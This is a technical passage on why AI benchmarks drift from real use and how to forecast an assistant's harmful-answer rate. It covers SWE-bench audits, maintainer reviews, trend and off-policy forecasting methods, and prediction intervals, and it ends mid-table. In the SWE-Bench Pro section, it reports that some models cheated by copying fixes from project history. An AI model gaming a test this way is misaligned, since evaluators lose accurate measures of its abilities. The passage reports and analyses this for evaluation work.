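Forecasts based on recent conversations can also be far off. The forecast for GPT-5.4's misuse of search was too low by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real service. All of these comparisons use ChatGPT traffic, which contains far less agentic work than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody has yet checked how well an old public dataset predicts failures in a product like Codex.

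### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Coding benchmarks have a longer record. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a problem that a user reported and the code as it was before anyone fixed it. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. The fix passes if the tests for the reported problem now succeed and the tests for everything else still do.

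Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. It published them that August as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard score in announcements of new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description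 did not mention. The remaining faulty tasks had other defects.

These percentages do not carry over to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, well above the earlier estimate. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

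Faulty tests create a gap between benchmark results and real use from the first day. The tests were as wrong in August 2024 as in February 2026, but they mattered less when models failed most tasks for other reasons.

Contamination is a separate problem that can grow over time. It occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers during training. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

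To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID number.

Bad tests lower the score and remembered answers raise it, so a score can look plausible without accurately reflecting the model's ability. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The recall tests show that the models had seen some tasks, but not how many points this added.

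A comparison of problems from before and after a model's training cutoff (the date at which its training data end) could put a number on it. A model may have seen answers to the earlier problems but cannot have memorised answers to the later ones. The later problems may also be harder, so the comparison needs a second model whose cutoff precedes both sets. Let $A$ be accuracy on the earlier problems and $A'$ accuracy on the later ones:

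$$\text{contamination effect} \approx (A_{\text{new}} - A'_{\text{new}}) - (A_{\text{old}} - A'_{\text{old}})$$

In an invented example, the new model scores 80% on the earlier problems and 60% on the later ones, while the old model scores 50% and 45%. The estimate is then $20 - 5 = 15$ points. The method assumes that the later problems would be harder by the same amount for both models, which is doubtful when one is much more capable.

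SWE-bench Verified can't be used to compare current models' scores on problems from before and after their training cutoffs. All its solutions were public by 2023, so it has no newer problems on which to test models trained on data from 2024 or later. The comparison works only if a benchmark keeps adding new, dated problems. OpenAI's evidence of contamination was that models could recall material from the benchmark, which doesn't show how much contamination affected their scores.

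Even without contamination, scores from different dates may not be comparable. In February 2026, Epoch AI moved its *SWE-bench Verified* page to a new version of its test software, with different tools and higher limits on how much text a model could process. Scores rose significantly, although the tasks and models had not changed. Plotting the old and new scores on one line would have made the software change look like progress in the models.

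OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its recall tests had found fewer and milder cases, but the new benchmark lost its usefulness faster than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit with AI agents then found 200 broken tasks (27%), and human reviewers found 249 (34%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

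The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count, so it must have passed some broken ones. That is possible because some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models used a simpler method, copying the answer from the project's own history of changes. Testers can prevent this kind of cheating during the test, as Epoch AI does by deleting the later history and blocking network access, but they can't prevent contamination, which happens earlier, in training.

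### Passing tests and having code accepted

Even a sound set of tests checks only whether code works. A project's maintainers also care whether a change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference by asking four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written a given change.

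The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. Since reviewers are evidently inconsistent or strict, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 points below the automated score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

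Most of this gap was present from the first day of use, because the tests never covered code quality. The gap may also be smaller in ordinary use, because the models had only one attempt at each task, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

METR also tested whether the gap was growing by fitting a straight line to each score against the models' release dates. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. That gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 20, which doesn't include the uncertainty from having only five models. When METR kept only the four models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For one of the three projects, the gap appeared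 to shrink.

METR calls this weak evidence, which seems right. The growth it shows can only reflect changes in the models, because the tasks were old and the same few people reviewed them. If maintainers become stricter or more lenient as more AI-written code reaches them, the real gap will change in ways these data do not capture.

Another response is to put the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this, built at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them reject a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets.

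One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But it broke the maintainer's rules, because the lines of a long warning would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends its output. In June 2026, the same model had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

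Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October with stricter criteria and larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition published scores for the same models on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
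| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On version 1.1, the six models scored within 8 points of each other. On the newer version, they are almost 22 points apart, and SWE-2 has dropped from third place to last. Only the test changed and the models did not, so this isn't drift in use, but it does show how much a first-day gap depends on the choice of tasks. A buyer who relied on version 1.1 would have thought SWE-2 nearly as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

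FrontierCode's scores can be lower than the share of acceptable solutions, because a solution that passes can still lose points for style. The benchmark also applies the maintainers' rules through automated tests and model graders. That should bring it closer to real acceptance than SWE-bench was, but measuring how close would require a comparison with live decisions, like the one METR made.

### Single tries and consistent accuracy

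Benchmarks usually report how often a model is right on one try, but people who use a system every day need it to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. For every family of question variants, they could find a right answer within four tries. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the average for these five models fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

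How far accuracy falls depends on whether the errors cluster. If a model always fails the same 3% of questions, it is consistently right on the other 97%. If it has an independent 3% chance of error every time, it gets $n$ answers in a row right with probability $0.97^n$, which is 89% for four answers and 54% for twenty. Similarly, if the chat assistant fails in 0.2% of conversations and the failures are independent, a user who holds 100 conversations has an 18% chance of getting at least one disallowed answer. A certificate should therefore state whether its limit applies to each conversation or to each user.

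This gap, too, was present from the first day, because Kelly and colleagues scored the same models in two ways at the same time. Their percentages do not apply to ordinary traffic either, because they kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and people would find the mistake absurd. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only assistant would probably do better.

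### Why these gaps give no monthly rate

None of these studies reports a monthly rate at which benchmarks and real use diverge. The closest figure is METR's 9.6 points a year, but it is uncertain enough that the true rate may be zero, and it tracks successive models rather than one model in service.

Dividing a gap by the age of the test does not give a reliable rate of divergence, because a single comparison does not show when the gap arose. For WildChat, the calculation would spread an error of 2.44 over two to three years. But if WildChat already mispredicted ChatGPT traffic by that factor in May 2024, the error has not grown since. If it matched the traffic perfectly then, all of the error is growth, which could have been steady or could have happened in one month when a new tool came out. The rise on SWE-Bench Pro does not give a reliable rate either, because much of it may be real improvement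 and nobody measured the same models' performance in use over those eight months.

OpenAI probably has the data for a first estimate. Williams and colleagues can replay the same WildChat conversations with any model whose production rates they have. If they kept one model and its system prompt fixed and compared its WildChat rates with its rates in real traffic each month, any growth in the error beyond sampling noise would come from changes in use. Their longest record for a single model is 14 weeks, six weeks shorter than the period the chat assistant's certificate has to cover.

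## Projecting a metric forward: averages, recent windows and trends

A company that has kept measuring its assistant since release can forecast from those measurements instead of relying on an old benchmark. The forecasting method it chooses can determine whether it issues a certificate.

Suppose the company grades a million conversations a month and finds these rates of harmful answers per 10,000 conversations (the figures are invented):

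| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 23 |

It wants to certify that the rate in month 11 will be at most 25. Four common methods give four different forecasts:

| Method | Calculation | Forecast for month 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | Mean of all eight months | 16.0 |
| Rolling window | Mean of months 6 to 8 | 20.3 |
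| Previous-rate baseline | Rate in month 8 | 23.0 |
| Trend forecast | Straight line through all eight months | 27.5 |

Only the line's forecast exceeds the limit. The forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the rate changes. The average weights all eight months equally as evidence about month 11, the previous-rate baseline holds the rate where it is, and the line continues a rise of about 1.8 a month. Sampling noise explains little of the spread, since with a million conversations the standard error of each monthly rate is below 0.5.

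The historical average seems the least plausible here, because the rate has been above 16 for four months. Yet benchmark scores are usually averages of this kind. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) criticises standard language-model benchmarks for pooling examples from many dates into one score. In its experiments, the previous-rate baseline and Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, both predicted later performance better than the pooled average did. The paper also proposes simple exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new measurement. If the company starts with an estimate of 10 and moves it halfway towards each month's measurement, the estimate reaches 20.7 by month 8.

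### How many months to average

Han and colleagues give a rule for choosing the window from the data, which balances the sampling error of a short window against the drift inside a long one. For each possible window of $k$ months, the company computes the average $\hat\mu_k$ and an allowance for sampling noise, $\hat\psi_k$, which depends on the number of conversations and how much their scores vary. It then compares the window with every shorter one:

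$$\hat b_k = \max_{i \le k}\Big(|\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_i| - (\hat\psi_k + \hat\psi_i)\Big)_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If two averages differ by no more than their combined noise allowances, the comparison gives no evidence that the older months are out of date. Any excess is an estimate of the bias from including those months. The company picks the window with the smallest total, $\hat b_k + \hat\psi_k$.

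For the monthly example, with 95% confidence, the calculation gives:

| Months averaged | Average | Noise allowance | Estimated bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 1.31 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 1.54 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 5.04 |

The rule gives a three-month window. The average over those months is 2.7 below the latest rate, and the two noise allowances add up to 3.0, so noise could explain the gap. Adding a fourth month would widen the gap to 3.5, which is more than the allowances cover.

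Rates of 18, 20 and 23, each with a standard error below 0.5, are clearly rising. The rule does not detect the rise because its allowances have to hold for every window at once, which makes them about four standard errors wide. With the less cautious setting that Han and colleagues used in their experiments, the rule would pick a two-month window and estimate 21.5.

What they prove is that the rule's error is close to the smallest error bound that any window could achieve, even though the company does not know how fast the rate is changing. They work out the case in which the average moves by at most $\Delta$ per period and each period supplies one observation between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

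$$(k-1)\Delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This expression is smallest for a window of order $\Delta^{-2/3}$, or about 100 periods when drift is 0.001 per period. That estimate ignores constant factors, and minimising the expression exactly gives 63 periods. Under the same scaling, if drift is eight times as fast, the window should be a quarter as long.

More data per period also shortens the best window. With $B$ observations in each period, the noise term becomes $1/\sqrt{kB}$, and the best length shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/3}$. A company that grades a million conversations a month can rely on the last month or two, while one that grades a few hundred has to include older months and accept some bias.

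The rule still estimates only the present rate, so a company that uses 20.3 as its forecast for month 11 is assuming that the rate will not change for three months. When a rate is rising, a window average is too low for the present and will be even further off later.

Han and colleagues tested a version of the rule for choosing between models. It applies the same calculation to the difference between two models' losses, then runs a knockout tournament among the candidates. One task was to estimate the weekly share of new machine-learning papers that were about deep learning, over 200 weeks, and the other was to predict apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months. The table gives the average squared error of the models selected using each window, so lower is better.

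| Window, in weeks or months | Deep-learning share (thousandths) | Dubai prices (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The adaptive rule did exactly as well as a fixed window of 16 on both tasks, though it was not the best on either. Its advantage is that it doesn't require knowing in advance that 16 is a good choice. Someone who chose a window of 64 after seeing the papers would have done badly in Dubai, where prices changed more abruptly.

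A more recent method, from Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replaces the window with wavelets, which split a series into an overall level and corrections at different timescales. In the simplest version, the latest rate of 23 is the overall average of 16, plus 3.5 for the last four months, plus 2 for the last two, plus 1.5 for the last one. The method shrinks every component, removes those too small to distinguish from noise, and adds up what remains.

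Baby and colleagues prove that this simple version is about as accurate as an earlier adaptive-window method. More elaborate wavelets did better in their experiments. Such wavelets can describe a steady trend with a few components, whereas a window would have to be very short to avoid bias. But this method, too, estimates only the latest value.

### Fitting a trend

No rolling window of any length could have forecast a breach in the monthly example, because an average of past rates cannot exceed the highest of them, 23. A method has to extrapolate to forecast 27.5.

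The standard way is regression on time. Put the $k$ past rates in a column $Y$. Choose some functions of time, write their values at time $t$ as a row $\phi(t)$, and stack the rows for all past months into a matrix $\Phi$. The least-squares forecast $h$ months ahead is

$$\hat y_{k+h} = \phi(k+h)\,(\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y$$

With $\phi(t) = (t, 1)$, this is a straight line. In the example, the line has a slope of 1.762 a month and passes through the average rate, 16, at the average date, month 4.5. Its value in month 11 is therefore $16 + 1.762 \times 6.5 \approx 27.5$.

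If $\phi(t) = 1$, then $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the number of months and $\Phi^\top Y$ is the sum of the rates, so the forecast for every future month is the historical average. Chandak and colleagues note in their work on safe policy improvement that methods which assume nothing changes amount to fitting a horizontal line.

The formula also shows why a line can forecast a value outside the range of the data, because the forecast is a weighted sum of past rates and some of the weights are negative. In the forecast for month 11, the month 8 rate has a weight of 0.67 and the month 1 rate has a weight of −0.42. If the rate in month 1 had been 12 instead of 10, the forecast would be 0.8 lower, because the line would rise less steeply.

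Those weights make the forecast more sensitive to noise. If the true rate never changed, the line's forecast for month 11 would still be right on average, but it would have nine times the variance of the historical average. The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Adding a squared term to the line barely improves the fit to the eight months, yet raises the forecast from 27.5 to 29.7.

### Estimating how a new policy would have done

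A system that has never run has no past measurements to fit a trend line to. If it chooses among a limited set of actions, importance weighting, the method behind the hotel click rates, can estimate what it would have scored in each past period, using logs from the system running then.

Suppose an assistant can respond to a borderline question in two ways: answer at once, or first ask what the user wants the information for. The old version answers at once 80% of the time, and a proposed version would do so 50% of the time. One month's log contains 1,000 borderline questions:

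| | Answers at once | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old version | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the new version | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conversations in the log | 800 | 200 |
| Harmful outcomes | 40 | 2 |
| Weight (new probability ÷ old) | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The old version's harmful rate was 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. For the new version, each harmful outcome counts according to its weight, which gives $40 \times 0.625 + 2 \times 2.5 = 30$, or 3.0%. In general, if the old policy $\beta$ took action $a_j$ in situation $x_j$ with outcome $r_j$, the estimate for the new policy $\pi$ is

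$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_j \mid x_j)}{\beta(a_j \mid x_j)}\, r_j$$

This is right on average, as long as the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take. If the old assistant had never asked first, its log would contain no record of what happens when an assistant does.

The estimate can be very noisy even when that condition holds. In the example, two more harmful outcomes among the 200 conversations where the assistant asked first would raise the estimate from 3.0% to 3.5%. When a task takes several steps, the weights multiply, so ten steps with a weight of 2.5 each give a single record a weight of about 9,500. A chat reply is a sequence of hundreds of word choices, so having a new language model answer the old conversations itself is usually more practical.

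### From marketing forecasts to Prognosticator

The idea of joining these two steps came from online advertising. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017), Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues wanted to predict how well a policy for choosing promotions would do if a company adopted it. The standard method estimated the policy's performance on each past visit and averaged the results. In their three years of data from one company's website, orders per visit rose substantially, so the average was always too low. They instead treated the estimates as a time series and forecast the next value.

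One study compared forecasts from the historical average with forecasts from ARIMA, a family of models that predict the next value from recent values, changes and errors. It tested both methods on a simulated car whose engine weakens over time and on data from three companies. For the car, the root-mean-square error was 17.2 with ARIMA and 68.2 with the average. At the company whose results changed most, ARIMA halved the error, from 0.0068 to 0.0033 orders per visit. ARIMA reduced the error by 14% at a company with mild changes, and the two methods did about equally well where little changed.

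Theocharous and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the hotel company's promotions, where ARIMA's error was 0.025 and the average's was 0.036. The click rate collapsed and then climbed back to near its starting level. A straight line fitted to the fall would have missed the recovery, but ARIMA forecast only one step at a time and could follow the rate down and back up. On data from a bank, where performance was stable, the two methods did equally well.

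These results are good evidence against using the historical average, but weaker evidence for extrapolating a trend, because the comparison left out the previous-rate baseline, which also tracks a changing series closely one step ahead. Certifying performance three months ahead is harder than forecasting the next step.

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) introduces Prognosticator, a method that uses regression on time instead of ARIMA. It estimates a policy's performance in each past episode by importance weighting, fits a curve to the estimates, and extends the curve to future episodes. It then adjusts the policy to improve that forecast, but certifying a fixed system requires only the forecast itself.

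The adjustment step favours policies that are improving. Suppose one policy has scored higher than another in every past episode, but the weaker policy has been catching up. Any average with positive weights would rank the stronger policy higher. Prognosticator can rank the weaker one higher because a fitted line gives early episodes negative weights. Chandak and colleagues used waves of different frequencies (a Fourier basis) instead of a straight line, so that the curve could follow any smooth trend.

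Like their method for safe policy improvement, Prognosticator assumes that performance follows a smooth trend. It also requires that the policy's own actions do not cause the changes in its environment, and that noise in one episode does not carry over to the next. These are strong conditions for a chat assistant.

Prognosticator was tested on three simulated problems: recommending products to a user whose interests change with the seasons, reaching a moving target, and setting insulin doses for a patient whose body responds differently over time. It was compared with one method that learned only from the newest data and another that learned from all past data equally. As the environment changed faster, the performance of both comparison methods deteriorated quickly, while Prognosticator's held up better. When the environment didn't change, learning from all past data worked best on the first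 two problems.

On the insulin problem, importance weighting was so noisy that the basic version of Prognosticator did no better than learning from all past data. A second version, which gives more influence to the episodes most relevant to the new policy, did well at every speed of drift.

For each method and problem, Chandak and colleagues searched 2,000 combinations of settings and reported the best performance. They found Prognosticator particularly sensitive to a setting that controls how much the policy explores. A company cannot tune a forecast on months that have not happened yet, so it should expect worse results than those reported.

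### Reusing seasons and weekdays

A smooth curve fitted to past dates captures repeating patterns poorly. Suppose that in month 8 the assistant's harmful rate was 22 on weekdays and 25.5 at weekends, which averages 23 over a week. If the limit of 25 applies to each day, previous Saturdays and Sundays provide the useful evidence about next Saturday.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, built a method called OPFV around this idea. The user chooses a label $g(t)$ for each date, such as the day of the week or the season. To forecast performance at a future time $t'$, OPFV keeps the past records with the same label and weights them up to make up for the ones it drops. If Mondays make up a seventh of the log, each Monday record gets a weight of 7 in a forecast for a Monday, and the rest get zero. The full estimate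 is

$$\hat V_{t'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{g(t_i)=g(t')\}}{p(g(t'))}\; w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i,t_i,a_i)\big) + \hat f_\pi(x_i,t')\right]$$

Here $p(g(t'))$ is the share of records with the right label, $w_i$ is the usual importance weight, and $r_i$ is the outcome. The fitted model $\hat f$ predicts outcomes from the situation, date and action, and $\hat f_\pi$ averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. The model is meant to capture changes that the labels miss, such as a difference between this Monday and last Monday.

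A label can only be used to forecast if it already appears in the past data. A company with eight months of data cannot use the calendar month to forecast month 11, because it has no earlier data from that calendar month, but it has data from more than thirty of each weekday. Finer labels reduce bias because the matching records are more alike, but they increase variance because there are fewer of them. Shimizu and colleagues therefore choose among candidate labels by estimating the bias and variance of each from the past data.

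In a simulation with eight seasons, the methods used data from one year to forecast the next. OPFV followed the seasonal swings closely, while Prognosticator was far off in some seasons. When the seasons explained little of the variation, all the methods performed about equally well.

They also used a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, to train policies for recommending videos, and evaluated them on the following month. The score was the share of a video that people watched, which can exceed 1 if they replay it.

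| Method | Average score over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, label chosen from data | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Regression that ignores time | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |

OPFV came first, but results varied a lot between runs. If the runs were independent, its lead over Prognosticator was only about one standard error. The scores are estimates from logged data, since nobody showed the recommendations to live users. Prognosticator also did worse than a method that ignores time.

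OPFV would also have missed the breach in month 11, at least with the random forest that Shimizu and colleagues used in their simulations. A random forest predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot predict a rise beyond the levels in its data. Forecasting a steady trend requires a different method from forecasting a repeating season.

### Systems that change their own environment

Every method so far assumes that the system's actions don't affect how the environment changes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out its motors and reduces all its later rewards.

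If each run lowers the reward by 2%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from the 13th day on. A forecaster who looked only at logs from a robot that mostly walked would see a slow decline, blame it on age, and predict the same slow decline for a robot that runs.

Their method, OPEN, drops the assumption that changes come from outside and replaces it with another, that the way changes happen is fixed. Performance may change from one episode to the next, but if the robot performs at a given level today and runs, the expected effect on tomorrow has to be the same in every episode. OPEN then learns that relationship and applies it repeatedly:

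1. It estimates the new policy's performance in each past episode by importance weighting.
2. It fits a function that predicts performance in the next episode from performance in the current one. The old policy caused the wear in the logs, so OPEN weights the records a second time to estimate the wear that the new policy would have caused.
3. It starts from the latest estimate and applies the function once for each future episode.

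The second step must also correct for noise in the estimates of current performance. Noise in a regression's input makes the relationship look weaker than it is, and more data does not fix this. OPEN therefore predicts each episode's performance from that of the previous episode and uses this smoother value as the input, a method called instrumental-variable regression.

In a test on the robot, the logs came from a policy that mostly made it walk, and the policy under evaluation made it run more often. OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster after the switch than it had in the logs. Chandak and colleagues also tested OPEN on a simulated car with engine wear, on air ambulances that get slower with use, and on the insulin problem. A method that ignored change made larger errors as the environments changed faster. Prognosticator did better than that method, and OPEN generally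 did better still, even on the insulin problem, where the policy doesn't affect how the patient's body changes.

Chandak and colleagues attribute the insulin result to the curves that Prognosticator fits, which extrapolate poorly and depend heavily on how many waves the user includes. OPEN's estimates can also become very noisy when conditions change quickly.

Chat assistants also change what their users ask, so they have the problem that OPEN addresses. But all four tests were simulations, and OPEN requires logs in which the old system sometimes behaved as the new one will. Predicting each value from the one before can also compound a rise. Without the weighting or noise correction, this method projects the monthly rates to 25.5 for month 9, 28.2 for month 10 and 31.1 for month 11.

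### When the trend stops

Suppose the company patches the fault behind most of the new harmful answers at the end of month 8, and the rate stays at 23. The line's forecast of 27.5 for month 11 is then 4.5 too high, and the previous-rate baseline is exactly right. If the company does nothing and the rate keeps rising by 1.8 a month, it will reach about 28.3 in month 11. The line will be off by less than 1 and the previous-rate baseline by more than 5.

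The eight measurements are the same in both cases, so the company has to rely on what it knows about which fault the patch fixed and what share of the harmful answers came from that fault. Anyone issuing a certificate should list their reason for expecting the trend to continue or stop among the assumptions.

If the company forecasts from the trend line and the patch works, it withholds a certificate that would have proved correct. If it forecasts from the previous rate and the rise continues, it issues a certificate that proves wrong. For a safety limit the second mistake is usually worse, so there is reason to prefer the higher forecast unless there is good evidence that the patch works.

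A fitted line is also slow to respond once the rise has ended. After two more months at 23, a line through all ten months still forecasts 26.1 for month 11, above the limit, because the eight rising months dominate the fit. The company could discard everything before the patch, but two points are too few to fit a new trend, so the sensible forecast would be the previous month's rate. Chandak and colleagues suggest extending Prognosticator with methods that detect breaks, but they did not test any.

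### Backtesting the choice

The company can at least check how each method would have done in the past. Thomas and colleagues did this by going through their data in order. At each point they gave every method only the earlier data, had it forecast the next value, and recorded the error. The random split into training and test data that is usual in machine learning would not work, because a method could then use data from month 7 to forecast month 6.

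Their forecasts reached one step ahead. A certificate for month 11, issued in month 8, reaches three, so the company should test three-month forecasts. If it requires at least three months of data for each forecast, it can make three tests:

| Forecast made in | Target | Actual rate | Historical average | Last three months | Previous rate | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Month 6 | 18 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 17.7 |
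| Month 4 | Month 7 | 20 | 12.5 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Month 5 | Month 8 | 23 | 13.4 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 21.9 |
| Average error | | | 7.8 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

The line is much more accurate than the other methods, and every forecast in the table is too low. But there are only three tests, they share most of their data, and all of them fall within one steady rise. They show that the line suits a period like months 1 to 8, but none of them includes a patch.

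Further testing would be slow to reveal that the trend had stopped. If the patch holds the rate at 23, the line's forecasts for months 9, 10 and 11 have an average error of 2.1, against 2.7 for forecasts that use the previous rate, even though the line does much worse in month 11. The company should therefore look at the size and direction of the most recent errors as well as the average. Errors of −1.1, +0.1, +1.9 and +4.5 in successive months are a clear sign that the line is now overshooting.

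Thomas and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of the underlying rate will appear to have errors in a backtest, because the measured rate it is compared with varies by chance. This affects all methods about equally, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the measured size of their errors. The problem is minor with a million conversations a month. With 10,000, a rate of 20 per 10,000 would have a standard error of about 4.5, and three tests could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

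The company also has to judge a method on different months from the ones it used to choose it. If it tries fifty methods, one of them will probably fit the past well by luck. Theocharous and colleagues describe the same risk in choosing promotion policies. If each safety test wrongly passes a bad policy 5% of the time, testing two can raise the chance of an error to 10%. They use part of the data to pick a single candidate and keep the rest for one final test. For a forecast, the company should keep back the latest months. A company with eight months of data can hardly spare any, and may do better to choose and record its method before looking at the results.

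## Putting an interval on the forecast and deciding whether to deploy

The straight line forecasts 27.5 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations in month 11, above the company's limit of 25. A certificate also needs a probability, which depends on how far off such forecasts tend to be. If they are often off by 5, the rate could well stay under the limit, but if they are rarely off by more than 2, it almost certainly won't. The company therefore needs a range around the forecast, and the same eight months of data give very different ranges depending on what the range is meant to contain.

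### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range for an unknown average or expected value. A prediction interval is a range for a single future measurement, and it is wider because that measurement has noise of its own. For $n$ monthly rates with mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% intervals are

$$\text{confidence: } \bar y \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \bar y \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

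The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. For eight months it is 2.36, larger than the familiar 1.96 because the company estimates $s$ from only eight monthly rates. The rates have a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 4.34, so the confidence interval is 12.4 to 19.6 and the prediction interval is 5.1 to 26.9.

The confidence interval lies well below 25, so a company that mistook it for a range of likely values for month 11 would issue the certificate. But four of the eight monthly values used to compute the interval (10, 12, 20 and 23) fall outside it. More data would make the mistake worse, because with a hundred times as many months and the same scatter, the interval would be about a tenth as wide, while single months would vary as much as before.

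The two-sided prediction interval contains all eight months and extends past the limit, but a certificate that the rate will be at most 25 concerns only the upper end. The multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 1.89, which gives a bound of 24.7, just inside the limit. A company could therefore use the right kind of interval and still issue the certificate. The formula treats the months as independent draws from one distribution, so shuffling them would not change the result.

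The fitted line uses their order. Its prediction interval for month $m$ is

$$\hat y_m \pm t_{n-2}\, s_r\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(m-\bar m)^2}{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

where $\hat y_m$ is the line's forecast, $m_i$ are the months in the data and $\bar m$ is their average, 4.5. The scatter around the line, $s_r$, is only 0.52, because the line accounts for nearly all the variation that made $s$ so large. With a multiplier of 2.45, the interval for month 11 is 25.6 to 29.3.

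| Interval | 95% range | One-sided 95% upper bound | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
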